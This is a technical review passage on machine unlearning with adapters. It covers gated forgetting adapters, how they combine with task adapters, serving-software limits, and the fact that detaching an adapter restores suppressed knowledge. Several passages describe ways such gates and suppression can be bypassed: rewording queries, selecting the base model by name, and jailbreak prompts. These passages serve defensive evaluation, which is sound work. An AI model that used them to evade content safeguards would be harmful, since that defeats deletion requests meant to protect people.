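Gao and colleagues' own system, O3, keeps one forgetting adapter for all requests and adds a detector for each request. The detectors estimate how closely an input resembles the deleted data, and the highest estimate, w(x), sets the strength of the adapter:

Wx + w(x)BAx.

The adapter is trained to give refusals or randomly chosen wrong options on the forget set, without any retain set. When a new request arrives, training continues from the current adapter with an added penalty, λ‖B_oldᵀB_new‖², which discourages the new columns of B from pointing the same way as the old ones. It isn't obvious why this should preserve earlier forgetting, since the new matrices replace the old. One possible reason is that all the requests teach much the same refusing behaviour. After four science topics, the penalty lowered accuracy on the deleted questions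 from 15.3 to 9.3 per cent. On CLINC150, a dataset for sorting users' queries by intent, it raised accuracy on the retained categories from 21.8 to 97.0 per cent.

Each detector is a copy of RoBERTa-large, a small language model, with its own low-rank adapter. At every layer, the software measures a new input's distance from the centre of the forget set's activations, adjusted for how widely they spread in each direction. It also measures the input's cosine similarity to the closest forget-set example. Another model draws a boundary around the scores typical of the forget set, and the input's distance from that boundary determines w(x).

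The printed formula for w(x) does not match the paper's description of detaching the adapter for unrelated inputs. The formula multiplies a number between 0 and 1 by 10 and applies a sigmoid, which returns at least 0.5, so the adapter would always run at half strength or more. The software presumably does something the formula leaves out.

On TOFU, O3 reduced Llama-2-7B's accuracy on the deleted authors from 85.3 to 15.5 per cent over three successive requests. Accuracy went from 85.8 to 84.9 per cent on the retained authors and from 89.0 to 88.8 on real authors. The closest usable rival, SOGD, trained on retain data and reached 17.4 per cent on the deleted authors, but its accuracy on real authors fell to 77.0. O3's unlearning also weakened less as requests accumulated. When the researchers split the 5 per cent forget set into five requests, accuracy on the deleted authors rose from 13.0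 to 17.0 per cent between the first request and the fifth, while for SOPO, another rival, it rose from 24.4 to 54.2.

The detectors require more computation as requests accumulate. Gao and colleagues put the extra computation at 5.6 per cent, or 709 million operations on top of the language model's 13,215 million. That covers only one detector, since RoBERTa-large has about 355 million weights and each takes about two operations. O3 runs every input through all its detectors, so a hundred requests would take about 71 billion operations, more than five times the language model's own computation. Running the detectors in parallel would shorten the delay without reducing the computation. Gao and colleagues suggest using the language model's own activations instead of RoBERTa's, which they expect to cut the extra computation by about 95 per cent.

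### LUMoE: sending each question to an adapter or to the base

LUMoE, the method in *MLUBench*, trains a separate refusal adapter for each request and uses GLM-4V-Plus, an external commercial model that handles images and text, as its router. Using two prompts, the router first classifies the topic of the question and picture, then chooses an entity from that class. LUMoE then applies the adapter for the request that lists this entity. If no request lists it, or the router is unsure and answers "None", LUMoE uses the unmodified base model.

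After all four requests, LUMoE scored between 0.95 and 1.00 for forgetting and between 0.88 and 0.94 on retained topics. The scores for the first request didn't change as later requests arrived, because adding an adapter doesn't change the existing ones. On TruthfulQA and three parts of MMBench, a general test of image understanding, no score fell by more than 0.5 percentage points.

Routing takes about two seconds per question, and merging an adapter takes about four more. At 170 megabytes each, a hundred adapters would take up 17 gigabytes, more than the 14 gigabytes of the language model's seven billion weights at two bytes each. One adapter can cover many entities, so not every request needs its own, but the researchers call handling millions of requests an open problem.

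### Gates inside image generators

SPM's gate scales an adapter according to the wording of the prompt, while the gates in later methods use the image as it forms. GLoCE (CVPR 2025) applies a low-rank change to the generator's image features only where those features indicate the unwanted concept, so it can change one figure in a scene without changing the background. The developer calculates its matrices from a few generation runs, without training.

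UnGuide (2026) combines the predictions of the base model and of the same model with a forgetting LoRA attached, without using a separate detector. It sets the balance according to how stable the first few denoising steps are, so that the adapter dominates when the prompt contains the erased concept and the base model dominates otherwise. Both methods are harder to evade by rewording alone than a gate that matches words, but a wrong decision still lets the original model generate the image.

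### When a gated adapter amounts to a filter

If an adapter makes a model refuse every question, and a gate activates it only for the forget set, the system behaves exactly like an input filter that returns a stock refusal. All the information about what to forget is in the gate. LUMoE is close to this because its adapters teach refusals and its score rewards them, so replacing the adapters with a fixed sentence would probably change the results very little.

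In two experiments, changing the gate but not the adapters weakened forgetting. MLUBench changed the router from GLM-4V-Plus to GPT-4o, and the forgetting score for films and famous people fell from 0.99 to 0.81. GPT-4o may have declined to name people in photographs, which would have sent questions about them to the unmodified model. Gao and colleagues replaced their adapter's graded strength with a switch that loaded the adapter only if the input's distance fell within the forget set's range. Accuracy on the deleted science questions rose from 9.3 to 38.0 per cent.

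An unusual phrasing may weaken an ungated adapter, but the adapter still changes the computation. If a gate misses the same phrasing, the user gets the full original model. The chance of a miss matters most when someone is trying to cause one. If each attempt independently has a 5 per cent chance of success, 20 rewordings would succeed at least once 64 per cent of the time. LUMoE's rule for "None" makes this worse because it sends every case that confuses the router to the model that still holds the knowledge. Sending those cases to a refusal adapter would be safer but would block more legitimate questions.

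The published attacks don't test this weakness very hard. LUMoE scored at least 0.95 on 15 of 16 sets of reworded questions, but the picture still showed the entity. Its lowest score on jailbreak prompts was also 0.95, but these are meant to break a model's refusals, not to disguise the subject. The attack on O3 replaced characters in the text, and accuracy on the deleted authors rose only from 15.5 to 17.4 per cent. None of these experiments described a person without naming or showing them, or asked for a list in which the deleted person would naturally appear. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their detector can't handle requests that depend on long context, such as forgetting one topic from a user's chat history.

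Gao and colleagues answer the objection that O3 is only an external block. They argue that unlearning directly in a very large closed model is expensive and degrades it unpredictably, and that users can't check which model a company runs in any case. Cryptographic proofs could verify an answer from O3 as well as one from an altered model. This defence is reasonable for a company that runs the model on its own servers, but much weaker for downloaded weights, because their owners can leave out the gate as easily as the adapter. The MLUBench researchers say that keeping their router closed is a practical barrier to attackers who would study its internals, and they leave open routers to future work.

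The best argument for gating is that it protects unrelated abilities. When MLUBench removed the gate and trained refusals through all four requests in sequence, the score on the first group's retained topics was 0.51 after the first request and 0.27 after the fourth, while LUMoE's stayed at 0.93. The comparison isn't clean, because the ungated run used a much lower learning rate and kept updating the same model, but the gap is still too large to ignore.

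O3 can also run the adapter at partial strength on a borderline input, whereas a plain filter can only block the input or let it through. Compared with the on-off switch, the graded version removed far more of the science knowledge and lowered accuracy on CommonsenseQA, a general reasoning test, only from 79.2 to 78.5 per cent.

A developer can test whether the adapter or the gate separates the forget set from everything else by holding the gate open, so the adapter is always active, and asking unrelated questions. If the model still answers them well, the adapter itself makes the separation and the gate is an extra safeguard. If the model refuses, the separation depends on the gate. Gao and colleagues' ablations vary the detector and the weighting but don't include this test, so O3's figures for retained knowledge reflect the adapter and the detectors together.

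## Running a forgetting adapter beside a model's own task adapters

Many descendant models get their specialized skill from a task adapter, so their owners would have to run a forgetting adapter beside it on the same frozen weights. Such combinations are rare today but would be common if hosts attached a forgetting adapter to every request. More than a fifth of the records in the commercial image service's log already showed at least one adapter being loaded.

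### How the two adapters combine

With a task adapter (B_t, A_t) and a forgetting adapter (B_f, A_f) attached, a layer computes

Wx + B_t A_t x + B_f A_f x.

Within a single layer, the two adapters' effects add exactly, because both receive the same input x and neither changes what the other adds. The effects don't add exactly across layers, because once the task adapter has changed one layer's output, a forgetting adapter in the next layer receives activations that differ from those it was trained on.

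For example, suppose activations have two numbers, and both layers pass their input on unchanged when no adapter is attached. The base model represents the forgotten content as (1, 0), and a forgetting adapter in layer 2 removes it by setting the first coordinate to zero, which leaves (0, 0). If a task adapter in layer 1 turns (1, 0) into (0.6, 0.8), which has the same length but a different direction, the forgetting adapter leaves (0, 0.8) instead of (0, 0). Adding the adapters' separate effects doesn't predict this result. The task adapter alone changes the activation by (−0.4, 0.8) and the forgetting adapter alone by (−1, 0), so adding both changes to (1, 0) gives (−0.4, 0.8).

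The remaining 0.8 matters only if later layers use the forgotten content in the second coordinate. Otherwise, the model has still forgotten it in practice. But a task adapter usually changes most layers, and training fits its parts to one another, so its parts in later layers may well use the content that the first part moved.

With the positions reversed, the forgetting adapter in layer 1 receives its usual input, while the task adapter in layer 2 receives altered activations. This protects the forgetting but puts task performance at risk. A developer could therefore try placing the forgetting adapter in the earliest layers, but UUE did the most damage to retained knowledge when applied to those layers.

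If an adapter's gate depends on the model's own activations, as GLoCE's does in image generators, a task adapter can also interfere with the gate by shifting those activations. SPM's gate and O3's detectors use only the input, so a task adapter doesn't affect them. O3 would lose this independence if it switched to the language model's activations to save computation.

### Three conflicts

A stack can fail because the task adapter weakens the forgetting, as in the example. This seems most likely when the task is close to the forgotten subject. *Hierarchical Federated Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) describes merging adapters trained to unlearn with adapters trained to retain. On TOFU, the retention adapters correlated negatively with the unlearning adapters, so adding one would cancel part of the other. A task adapter trained on neighbouring material might do the same, even though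 it was trained for a different purpose.

The forgetting adapter can also damage the task. This is sometimes unavoidable because the task depends on the knowledge being suppressed, as when a forgetting adapter suppresses knowledge of how to attack computer systems and a company's task adapter teaches the model to find security holes in the company's code. Other damage is accidental, because forgetting tends to spread. *A Model Merging Approach for Continual MLLM Unlearning* (2026) merged separately trained forgetting adapters for models that handle images and text. It found that an adapter trained for one forgetting request also affected the topics of other requests, so leaving out the adapter for a topic did not fully restore that topic. An adapter with such side effects could presumably affect someone's task too.

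The remaining conflict arises when the task adapter's own training data contain the forgotten material, so the adapter puts it back. A newspaper might fine-tune an adapter on its archive, which includes articles about a person whose details the base model's developer has since suppressed. A stronger forgetting adapter is a poor remedy because it still targets only what W holds. The newspaper can retrain its adapter without the articles or remove the facts from it, as Yagnik and colleagues do with MAAT. Someone who downloaded the task adapter from a public hub may have no access to its training data and so may not know about the problem.

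### What experiments on stacked adapters have found

No one seems to have published a test of a forgetting adapter loaded beside independently trained task adapters. *UnGuide* combines a forgetting adapter for an object, such as a dog, with one for an artistic style, such as Van Gogh's, but neither is a task adapter. The best available evidence comes from stacks made only of task adapters.

*Audit Before You Merge* added four public adapters, for mathematics, code, general language tasks and medicine, to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and measured the effect on GSM8K and on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems.

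| Adapters added | GSM8K | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.7% | 62.8% |
| All four at full strength | 60.3% | 44.5% |
| All four at half strength | 70.5% | 56.1% |
| All four at 0.3 strength | 67.5% | 59.8% |
| Mathematics at −0.5, others at full strength | 67.2% | 55.5% |

On GSM8K, most of the loss at full strength came from the adapters' individual effects, although the paper treats it as interference. Attached alone, the code adapter changed the score by −2.2 points, mathematics by −4.7, general language by −5.3 and medicine by +1.6. These changes add up to −10.6, close to the 10.5 points that the full stack lost. On Mistral-7B, two adapters that changed the score by +2.9 and −13.3 on their own lost only 5.1 points together, about half of what addition predicts. Each score has a standard error of more than a point, so the sums are rough. Still, a forgetting adapter with a small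 side effect could push an already weakened descendant below what its owner accepts, even if the adapter's effect simply adds to the existing loss.

An adapter's size was a poor predictor of how much harm it did. The mathematics adapter changed the weights about 16 times as much as the general language adapter, measured by the Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of the squared changes), but it lowered the GSM8K score slightly less.

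Faulty adapters can make a stack look much worse than it is. The researchers' original selection included one adapter made for Llama 3 instead of 3.1 and another that was nearly empty. With those two in place of the code and medical adapters, the stack lost 21.7 points on GSM8K, compared with 9.2 for the four sound adapters in the same series of runs. Nearly all of the difference came from the Llama 3 adapter. Adding it to the four sound adapters reduced the score from 61.5 to 38.1 per cent, while adding the nearly empty one reduced it by 0.3 points.

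Empty adapters are a more serious problem for tests of forgetting. In the random sample of public adapters, 11 of the 62 that loaded barely changed the weights. Someone who stacked a forgetting adapter on one of those would find the forgetting intact and might conclude that task adapters don't weaken it.

A brief trial doesn't reveal that an adapter was made for a different base model. On ten short prompts, the wrong-base adapter agreed with the unmodified model on the most likely next token 80 per cent of the time, the same rate as the sound code adapter. The wrong-base adapter's hub page listed it as suitable for Llama 3.1, but its configuration file named Llama 3. Anyone can quickly check that file before attaching a forgetting adapter.

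*Stacked LoRA* (Patil, Sanam and Atre, 2025) trains adapters one after another, each with the earlier ones frozen and attached, and adds them all together. On Llama-3.2-1B, a single run on four text-classification tasks ended with an average accuracy of 92.75 per cent and no loss on earlier tasks. But the evaluation of each task switched off every adapter trained after it, so later adapters could not interfere. The result is therefore little evidence of how adapters perform when they have to work at the same time. On scrambled images of handwritten digits, accuracy on the first task still fell from 97.2 to 72.6 per cent as training continued, perhaps because the tasks shared an output layer that kept changing.

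Patil and colleagues also describe unlearning a task by leaving out its adapter. This is safe for earlier tasks but not for later ones because, as Sweeney explains, anything trained afterwards was trained with that adapter in place.

### Whether the files reveal a conflict

Developers would like to predict conflicts from the adapter files without running every combination. The usual measure is the cosine similarity of the two updates, with each product BA flattened into a vector. Many merging methods try to make adapters orthogonal (a cosine of zero), on the theory that updates in unrelated directions won't interfere with each other.

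The two-layer example shows a gap in this theory. The task adapter changes only layer 1 and the forgetting adapter changes only layer 2, so the cosine between the two updates over the whole model is exactly zero, yet the forgetting still fails.

Sivaramakrishnan, Kombaiah Seetha and colleagues (2026), in *PermDoRA*, tested the theory that overlapping update directions cause interference between adapters, using Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. They trained separate adapters for subjects such as art, geography and history and combined two or three at a time, either by plain averaging or by averaging the directions of the updates separately from their sizes. The second method should have scored higher if the theory were right, but the two scored within about 0.01 percentage points of each other on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The researchers conclude that cosine similarity and orthogonality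 are weak predictors of how well adapters combine, and attribute the interference to nonlinear interactions inside the model.

This conclusion is plausible, but the experiment supports it only weakly. The combined Llama adapters answered about 0.5 per cent of the questions correctly, no better than the model without any subject adapter, so there was almost no performance for a measure to predict. The researchers averaged the adapters instead of adding them, which cut each to half or a third of its strength. They attribute the tie to the updates pointing nearly the same way, but the cosines they measured on Llama averaged only 0.15. They didn't test the nonlinear explanation directly, and none of their adapters was trained to forget.

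*Mostly Reading* (2026) gives a simpler reason to distrust a low cosine. Because A starts at random, each adapter can at first change the weights only along the few input directions its own A picks out. If two adapters start from different random matrices and receive identical gradients, their cosine would be about r/d, the rank divided by the number of input dimensions. With a rank of 16 and 4,096 dimensions, that is 0.004, so two adapters can look orthogonal after learning the same thing. Across 11,175 pairs of adapters trained on documents, the researchers measured a mean cosine of 0.0066, which is close to zero but nearly four times the value expected from the random starts in their own models.

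Other results suggest that geometry matters more. *Predicting Mergeability of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning Updates* (2026) reports that interference depends almost entirely on whether two adapters collide in the directions to which the model's output is most sensitive. Plain cosine similarity weights all directions equally and could easily miss a collision in a few of them, which would make this result compatible with Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues' findings. However, measuring sensitivity requires the model and some data as well as the adapter files. Even strict orthogonality may not be enough. *Rethinking Inter-LoRA Orthogonality in Adapter Merging* (2025) reports that enforcing it on adapters of the kind people combine to draw a given object in a given style did not, on its own, separate their effects cleanly. For now, a low cosine between a forgetting adapter and a task adapter is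 not a reason to skip testing them together.

### Choosing the strengths

The simplest setting to change is the constant that multiplies each adapter's contribution. In *Audit Before You Merge*, halving this constant for all four adapters restored the GSM8K score to its original level and recovered almost two thirds of the loss on HumanEval. A search for the best strength of each adapter did no better. It chose −0.5 for the mathematics adapter, which means subtracting it, and the result scored lower than halving on the full GSM8K test.

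Halving is less suitable when one of the adapters is a forgetting adapter, since it also halves the correction. In the two-layer example, a forgetting adapter at half strength leaves (0.3, 0.8). Halving the task adapter instead changes the content to (0.8, 0.4), and the full forgetting adapter then leaves (0, 0.4), half as much as when both adapters are at full strength. However, this also weakens the task adapter.

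Making the forgetting adapter stronger helps only if its direction is right, as the nudity SPM's apparently was on DreamShaper. In the example, doubling the strength overshoots on the first coordinate and doesn't change the second, leaving (−0.6, 0.8). A developer can check the direction by trying several strengths. If forgetting stops improving while task performance keeps getting worse, more strength won't help.

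*A Margin Perspective on LoRA* (2026) gives a formula for each adapter's margin when the adapters' tasks are nearly independent. The margin is roughly how safely the model gets that adapter's task right, relative to the model's overall weight size. It grows with the adapter's own strength and shrinks as the others get stronger, so a strong task adapter could make the forgetting less robust even without a collision. The formula doesn't cover a task adapter that moves the forgotten content, because the two tasks are then no longer independent.

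### Training one adapter with the other attached

The order in which a user loads the two adapters doesn't change the sum B_t A_t x + B_f A_f x. Training order matters, though, because an adapter trained second can adjust to the first.

The owner of a descendant could train the task adapter with the forgetting adapter frozen and attached, so that the task adapter would learn to compensate for any damage. But this training doesn't penalize relearning, so the task adapter may rebuild the forgotten knowledge if it helps with the task. The owner would also have to retest the task adapter whenever the developer issued a new forgetting adapter.

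The developer could instead train the forgetting adapter with sample task adapters attached, using a different one at each step. The frozen task adapter adds little computation, and the forgetting adapter would have to work on activations changed by several different task adapters. Nobody seems to have published this method for forgetting adapters.

The more varied the sample of task adapters a forgetting adapter is trained with, the more of the model it would have to disturb. Suppose one sample adapter turns the forgotten content into (0.6, 0.8) and another turns it into (0.6, −0.8). Deleting the first coordinate is no longer enough, so the forgetting adapter has to delete both. That takes rank two instead of one and destroys anything else the model stored in the second coordinate.

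The developer would also need good sample adapters, and most of the public ones in the random audit were unusable for the base model. Training new ones might take less compute than expected. *Predicting Mergeability* reports that an adapter's direction is largely settled after a tenth of its training, while its size keeps growing several-fold. A developer could stop training the samples early and scale them up, although nobody has shown that using such samples prepares a forgetting adapter for fully trained ones.

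### Support in current software

Only some common software applies several adapters to one request. In several cases a user could think forgetting is active when it isn't.

Hugging Face's *PEFT documentation* shows how to run two adapters at once in PEFT, a widely used adapter library, by passing both names to the function set_adapter. Without that step, only the first adapter is active, so a script that loads the task adapter and then the forgetting adapter could hold both in memory but use only the task adapter. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* describes a function of the same name that activates one adapter and disables the others. Code that uses it to switch from a legal adapter to a medical one would also turn off the forgetting adapter. An operator can check with another function that lists the active adapters. Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for image generators, can also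 attach several adapters and turn each on or off, according to Hugging Face's *PEFT* page for it.

vLLM, a program for serving language models to many users, is more restrictive. vLLM's *LoRA Adapters* page explains that different requests can use different adapters in parallel, but "we only allow one LoRA per prompt". An operator can register a default adapter for each type of input, such as audio or images. If a request contains several types with an adapter each, vLLM applies none of them. An operator who relied on these defaults for forgetting would lose it on exactly those mixed requests.

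The first of two ways around the limit is to join the two adapters into one, as in the repackaging of LoKU, after multiplying each adapter's scaling constant into its matrices. The combined adapter exactly matches the sum of the two, but their ranks add, so a task adapter of rank 16 and a forgetting adapter of rank 32 need a server that accepts rank 48. A company with a hundred task adapters would need a hundred combined files and would have to rebuild them all after each new deletion. Ludwig's *Multi-Adapter PEFT* documents a function that merges several named adapters into one after training. Some merging methods, such as that of Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues, compress the result to a lower rank, which can undo the forgetting because compression keeps the largest components. If the task adapter's components have sizes 5, 4, 3 and 2 and the forgetting adapter's have sizes 1 and 0.5, all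 in unrelated directions, compressing to rank four keeps the whole task adapter and deletes the whole forgetting adapter.

The operator can also merge the forgetting adapter into the base weights that the server loads, then serve each task adapter as usual. The output is the same as with both adapters attached, and the forgetting applies to every request, including those that use no task adapter. vLLM lets users select either an adapter or the base model by name in each request, so if the forgetting adapter were one of the named options, a user could avoid it by selecting the base model.

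vLLM also lets operators restrict adapters to certain matrices to improve speed. Limiting them to the attention layers would presumably remove the part of a forgetting adapter that works in the feed-forward layers, and Cha and colleagues found that attention layers alone were not enough to meet their forgetting target.

### What a test of the whole stack should measure

A developer has to run the task adapter (T) and the forgetting adapter (F) together and compare the result with each one alone. Testing F on the base model and T on its task does not show how they behave together.

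| Score | Compare | With | A difference means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the forget set | Base + F | Base + T + F | The task adapter weakens the forgetting or brings in the material itself |
| Accuracy on the forget set | Retrained model | Retrained model + T | The task adapter's own data contain the material |
| Accuracy on the task | Base + T | Base + T + F | The forgetting adapter damages the task |
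| General ability | Sum of the separate changes | Change with both attached | The adapters interact beyond their individual side effects |

With real data there is no retrained model, so the nearest substitute for the second row is to search the task adapter's training data for the forgotten material, if the adapter's maker will share that data.

The forget-set questions should include rewordings and questions in the style of the task, because the task adapter changes activations most on these. A model with a medical adapter may refuse to discuss a patient in ordinary conversation but still give the patient's details when asked to write a discharge summary.

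The sample should include task adapters for unrelated subjects, task adapters for subjects close to the forget set, and at least one adapter deliberately trained on some of the forgotten material. If the developer trained the forgetting adapter with sample adapters attached, the test should use different ones. Every task adapter should first pass the checks that it matches the base model and changes its behavior, since an adapter with no effect makes the forgetting look safe.

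The developer should report the worst combination as well as the average. *Predicting Mergeability* found that the most badly matched pair, not the average pair, determined the damage to a merged set of adapters. Suppose the developer tests 20 task adapters, and forget-set accuracy stays at 20 per cent with 19 of them but rises to 80 per cent with the last. The average is only 23 per cent, but for everyone who uses the last adapter, the model still answers most of the forget-set questions correctly.

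## Removing the adapter and what comes back

A forgetting adapter suppresses material only while someone runs it. The argument that detaching it brings everything back rests on three premises:

1. Training the adapter leaves the base weights W exactly as they were.
2. The original model's behaviour depends on those weights alone.
3. Whoever holds the weights can run them without the adapter.

If all three hold, the forgotten material returns in full, and recovering it takes no data and no training.

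Removing the adapter undoes the unlearning by design. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* states that "removing the adapter restores the original block computation". On TOFU's 1 per cent forget set, detaching UUE-L would return Llama-2-7B's ROUGE score from 0.449 to the original 0.952. Recovering the knowledge by relearning, by comparison, requires some related data and a fine-tuning run.

Some papers count the unchanged weights as a merit without noting that the information must still be in them. Liu and colleagues, for example, claim that LUNE removes the requested information and also leaves the original parameters unchanged. The UUE paper calls filters and prompts insecure because the model behind them is unchanged and may still reveal the knowledge under adversarial queries. It groups adapters with methods that update parameters, but anyone who detaches a UUE adapter also gets the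 unchanged model.

The second premise has a few exceptions. For example, LoKU alters the base, so it is no longer the original model, and in the experiments of Yagnik and colleagues the base never held the facts. Full recovery also means recovering only as much as the original model knew.

### Who can detach the adapter

The premises hold to different degrees depending on who has the weights.

| Premise | Company serves the model and keeps the weights | Open base with an optional adapter | Descendant whose holder cooperates |
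|---|---|---|---|
| The weights stay unchanged | True | True | True of the descendant's weights, W + D |
| Behaviour depends on those weights alone | Mostly, though the company's filters and system prompt also affect what users see | True | True, but detaching gives back the descendant, not the base |
| The holder can run them without the adapter | Company staff, or a thief who copies the weights | Anyone who downloads the base | The holder, and anyone who receives the files |

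*Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (Dang, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) describes the first setting, in which users see only inputs and outputs and know nothing about the weights, while the provider can read and change all of them. Users can't detach the adapter, but they can still try to draw out the material with clever prompts, so it matters how well the model has forgotten it. Whether the adapter stays attached depends on the provider's controls, such as who may change the server's configuration and whether a user can select the base model by name.

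If the base model is openly available, no one has to detach the adapter to recover the forgotten material. The base and the adapter are separate downloads, so anyone who downloads only the base gets the original model, even without knowing that the adapter exists.

The holder of a cooperating descendant could detach the adapter but has decided not to, so the risk depends on how the holder makes the model available. If a hospital runs the descendant on its own servers, its staff are in the same position as a company's customers. If the hospital uploads the descendant and the adapter to a public hub, anyone who downloads them can leave the adapter out. Detaching the adapter restores W + D, including any base knowledge that survived fine-tuning and anything that fine-tuning added.

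### Returning to the old file

For open models, defenders of adapters have a good answer to this argument. If the developer edits W directly and publishes the new weights, copies of the old file stay in circulation. Anyone who has a copy can load it to recover the forgotten material, which is as easy as leaving out an adapter and gives the same model. Against that person, editing the weights, or even retraining the model perfectly, achieves no more than a detachable adapter.

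This answer works only if W is already public. If the unlearning request arrives before release, the developer can edit the weights and publish only the edited version. Releasing W with an adapter would instead make the unwanted knowledge public for the first time.

Editing the weights also helps after release, because it changes what new users get. A hub can withdraw the old weights, W, which makes them harder to find. A developer who relies on an adapter has to keep W available, because the adapter is useless without it. If a model stays popular for years, many of its users will have arrived after the deletion request, and most of them will probably run whatever the official page offers.

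### Losing the adapter by accident

Many people who run the original model won't be trying to recover the forgotten material. An engineer may copy the base to a new server and miss the adapter's folder. A program may load the adapter but activate only a different one, as can happen with PEFT. A conversion script may write a quantised copy of the base without opening the adapter.

These mistakes are hard to notice. A missing task adapter leaves the model without a skill that its users expect, but a missing forgetting adapter only lets the model answer a few more questions. Its benchmark scores may even rise, because forgetting usually reduces general ability somewhat. An operator could guard against this by asking the model some forget-set questions at every start-up and refusing to serve it if it answers them correctly. But the questions would reveal what the model is supposed to have forgotten,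 so the operator would have to protect them too.

The risk of losing the adapter grows with each generation of descendants. If developers kept it nine times out of ten at each generation, only 59 per cent of fifth-generation models would still have it. If the weights themselves are edited, fine-tuned models inherit the edit automatically.

However, unlearning by editing the weights can also be reversed. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) finds that fine-tuning an unlearned model on harmless data tends to bring back the forgotten content, which ideally wouldn't happen with a model retrained without that content. According to Dang and colleagues, researchers have also seen forgotten knowledge return after other steps, including quantisation and fine-tuning on unrelated tasks.

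The results vary between models. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) reports that four-bit quantisation, prompt and jailbreak attacks, and in-context recovery all failed to restore knowledge in a Yi-6B model that had undergone gradient ascent. Only further training of the weights worked. The paper calls the model's condition "reversible catastrophic forgetting", so the model may have been too damaged for the other methods to reach the knowledge. Quantising edited weights may therefore restore some of the material or none of it, whereas a conversion that drops the adapter restores all the base model's knowledge, apart from any damage done by the conversion itself.

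### Suppression and removal from the weights

In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) distinguish between removing training data's influence on a model's parameters and suppressing content in its outputs. Achieving one doesn't guarantee the other. A model retrained without any copyrighted picture of Spiderman might still draw something that resembles him by generalising from the remaining pictures, while one that refuses to draw him may still have all the original pictures' influence in its weights. Bogen and colleagues add that nobody can find and delete a single item in a model's parameters as they could in a database.

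A detachable adapter can only suppress knowledge, not remove it, however its developer trains it. *SoK* associates removal with methods that change the parameters, typically by gradient ascent, and suppression with methods that act on the input, the hidden states or the output scores. It also notes that true removal often requires changing all the parameters. An adapter trained by gradient ascent has the same objective as the removal methods, but it changes only the hidden states and leaves the base model's parameters W unchanged.

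Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, would reserve the term "machine unlearning" for methods that aim to match a retrained model. They regard methods that leave the weights unchanged, such as output filters, as external to the model. They don't list adapters among these methods, and adapters are harder to classify. The paper's definition allows researchers to compare either parameters or behaviour with the retrained model's, so W with a very good adapter could count as unlearned on behaviour alone.

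The result is different if the comparison covers everything the developer hands over. Let S be the set of releases from which a recipient can obtain a model that recites the deleted novel. If the original model recited it, releasing W with an adapter always falls in S. Suppose that releasing a retrained model does so with probability 0.001. With ε = 1, the definition of approximate unlearning requires

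1 ≤ e × 0.001 + δ,

so δ must be at least 0.997. Any procedure at all satisfies the definition when δ = 1, so this is almost no guarantee. The objection doesn't apply to a company that releases only the model's answers, because it never hands over W.

Yoon and colleagues also discuss abilities that a model derives from the forget set. In their example, a developer trains a model, without permission, on mathematical solutions generated by another company's model and later has to unlearn them. A forgetting adapter could stop the model from answering the questions in that dataset, but the general mathematical skill it gained from the solutions would probably remain. A developer who included mathematics in the retain set would deliberately preserve that skill. If a model retrained without the solutions would lack the skill, true unlearning should remove it too.

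They accept that withholding answers is often enough when the aim is only to control what users see. It isn't enough when the forgetting has to survive changes to the model after training, and removing the adapter is about the simplest such change.

Methods that edit the weights also often suppress information without deleting it. *Suppression or Deletion* (2026) examines 12 unlearning methods for image classifiers. It uses sparse autoencoders, which break a layer's activations into separate features, to find the features specific to a forgotten class, and then steers the model with them as it runs. For most of the methods, this restored much of the model's ability to recognize the class, so the middle layers still held the information and only the final decision had changed. In this respect, edited weights and adapters differ less than the terms "removal" and "suppression" suggest, although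 the result may not carry over to language models.

Dang and colleagues similarly compare unlearning in language models to planting a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave. Unlearning trains the model to react to words from the forget set, so a single such word in an unrelated question can spoil the answer. When the unlearning is stored in a detachable adapter, this reaction is stored there too, so detaching the adapter removes both the side effect and the forgetting.

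*Hidden not Deleted* (2026) studies suppression in a model simple enough to measure each effect separately. As a simplified example, suppose a model reports that an attribute is present when the attribute's activation plus a constant, the bias, is above zero. The activation is 3 when the attribute is present and 0 when it is absent, and the bias is −1, so the sums are 2 and −1. If unlearning lowers the bias to −6, the sums become −3 and −6, and the model never reports the attribute. Raising the bias by 5 restores perfect recognition. If unlearning had instead changed the earlier layers so that the activation was 0 in both cases, no change to the bias would restore recognition.

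The paper works out when changing the bias can't recover the attribute. It also finds that training the model's other outputs can weaken the attribute's representation, even when the attribute's own output isn't trained.

An adapter can change either the model's final decision or its earlier layers. Changing the earlier layers is worthwhile in a hosted model, because customers can attack the model only with the adapter attached. It doesn't help against someone who can detach the adapter, because detaching it undoes both kinds of change.

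### Deleting a module that taught the model something

When an adapter holds the knowledge to be deleted, detaching it is meant to cause forgetting rather than reverse it. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Interference-Aware Multi-Task Unlearning*, study models that perform several tasks with the same underlying weights. In one of their examples, a company must remove an image from person identification but may keep it for recognising actions. The company could give each task its own adapter and delete the one for identification. In a footnote, the researchers warn that this doesn't guarantee complete forgetting, because the shared weights may still hold information about the task.

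This is a warning, not an experimental result, but the reasoning is sound. If the company trained the shared weights along with the adapters instead of freezing them throughout, those weights also learned from the identification labels. So before a company relies on deleting an adapter, it has to know which weights were changing during the adapter's training. Huang, Chen and colleagues avoid the question by using a low-rank update to unlearn and merging it into the shared weights at the end.

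### When reversibility helps

Being able to undo a deletion is useful when the deletion was a mistake. A developer might suppress information about the wrong person because two people share a name, or honour a copyright claim that a court later rejects. If the developer trained a separate adapter for each request, it can remove the mistaken one and keep the others.

Edited weights are harder to correct. If the third of ten deletion requests was a mistake, the developer would have to restore a copy of the model saved before that request and repeat the seven later deletions. A system such as O3, which keeps training one adapter for all requests, has the same problem.

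Zhong, Bao and colleagues (2025) designed FUSED, the method in *Unlearning through Knowledge Overwriting*, to be reversible. It is for federated learning, in which many participants train a shared model on their own data and send a server only their updates. Zhong and colleagues argue that participants may change their minds about deletion and that existing methods can't restore the lost knowledge quickly.

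FUSED freezes the model and picks the layers that change most when participants train on their own data. For each of these layers, it builds a sparse adapter, a matrix with most of its entries discarded at random. The remaining participants then train these adapters on their data to override what the model learned from the departing participant. The server can restore the original model by removing the adapters.

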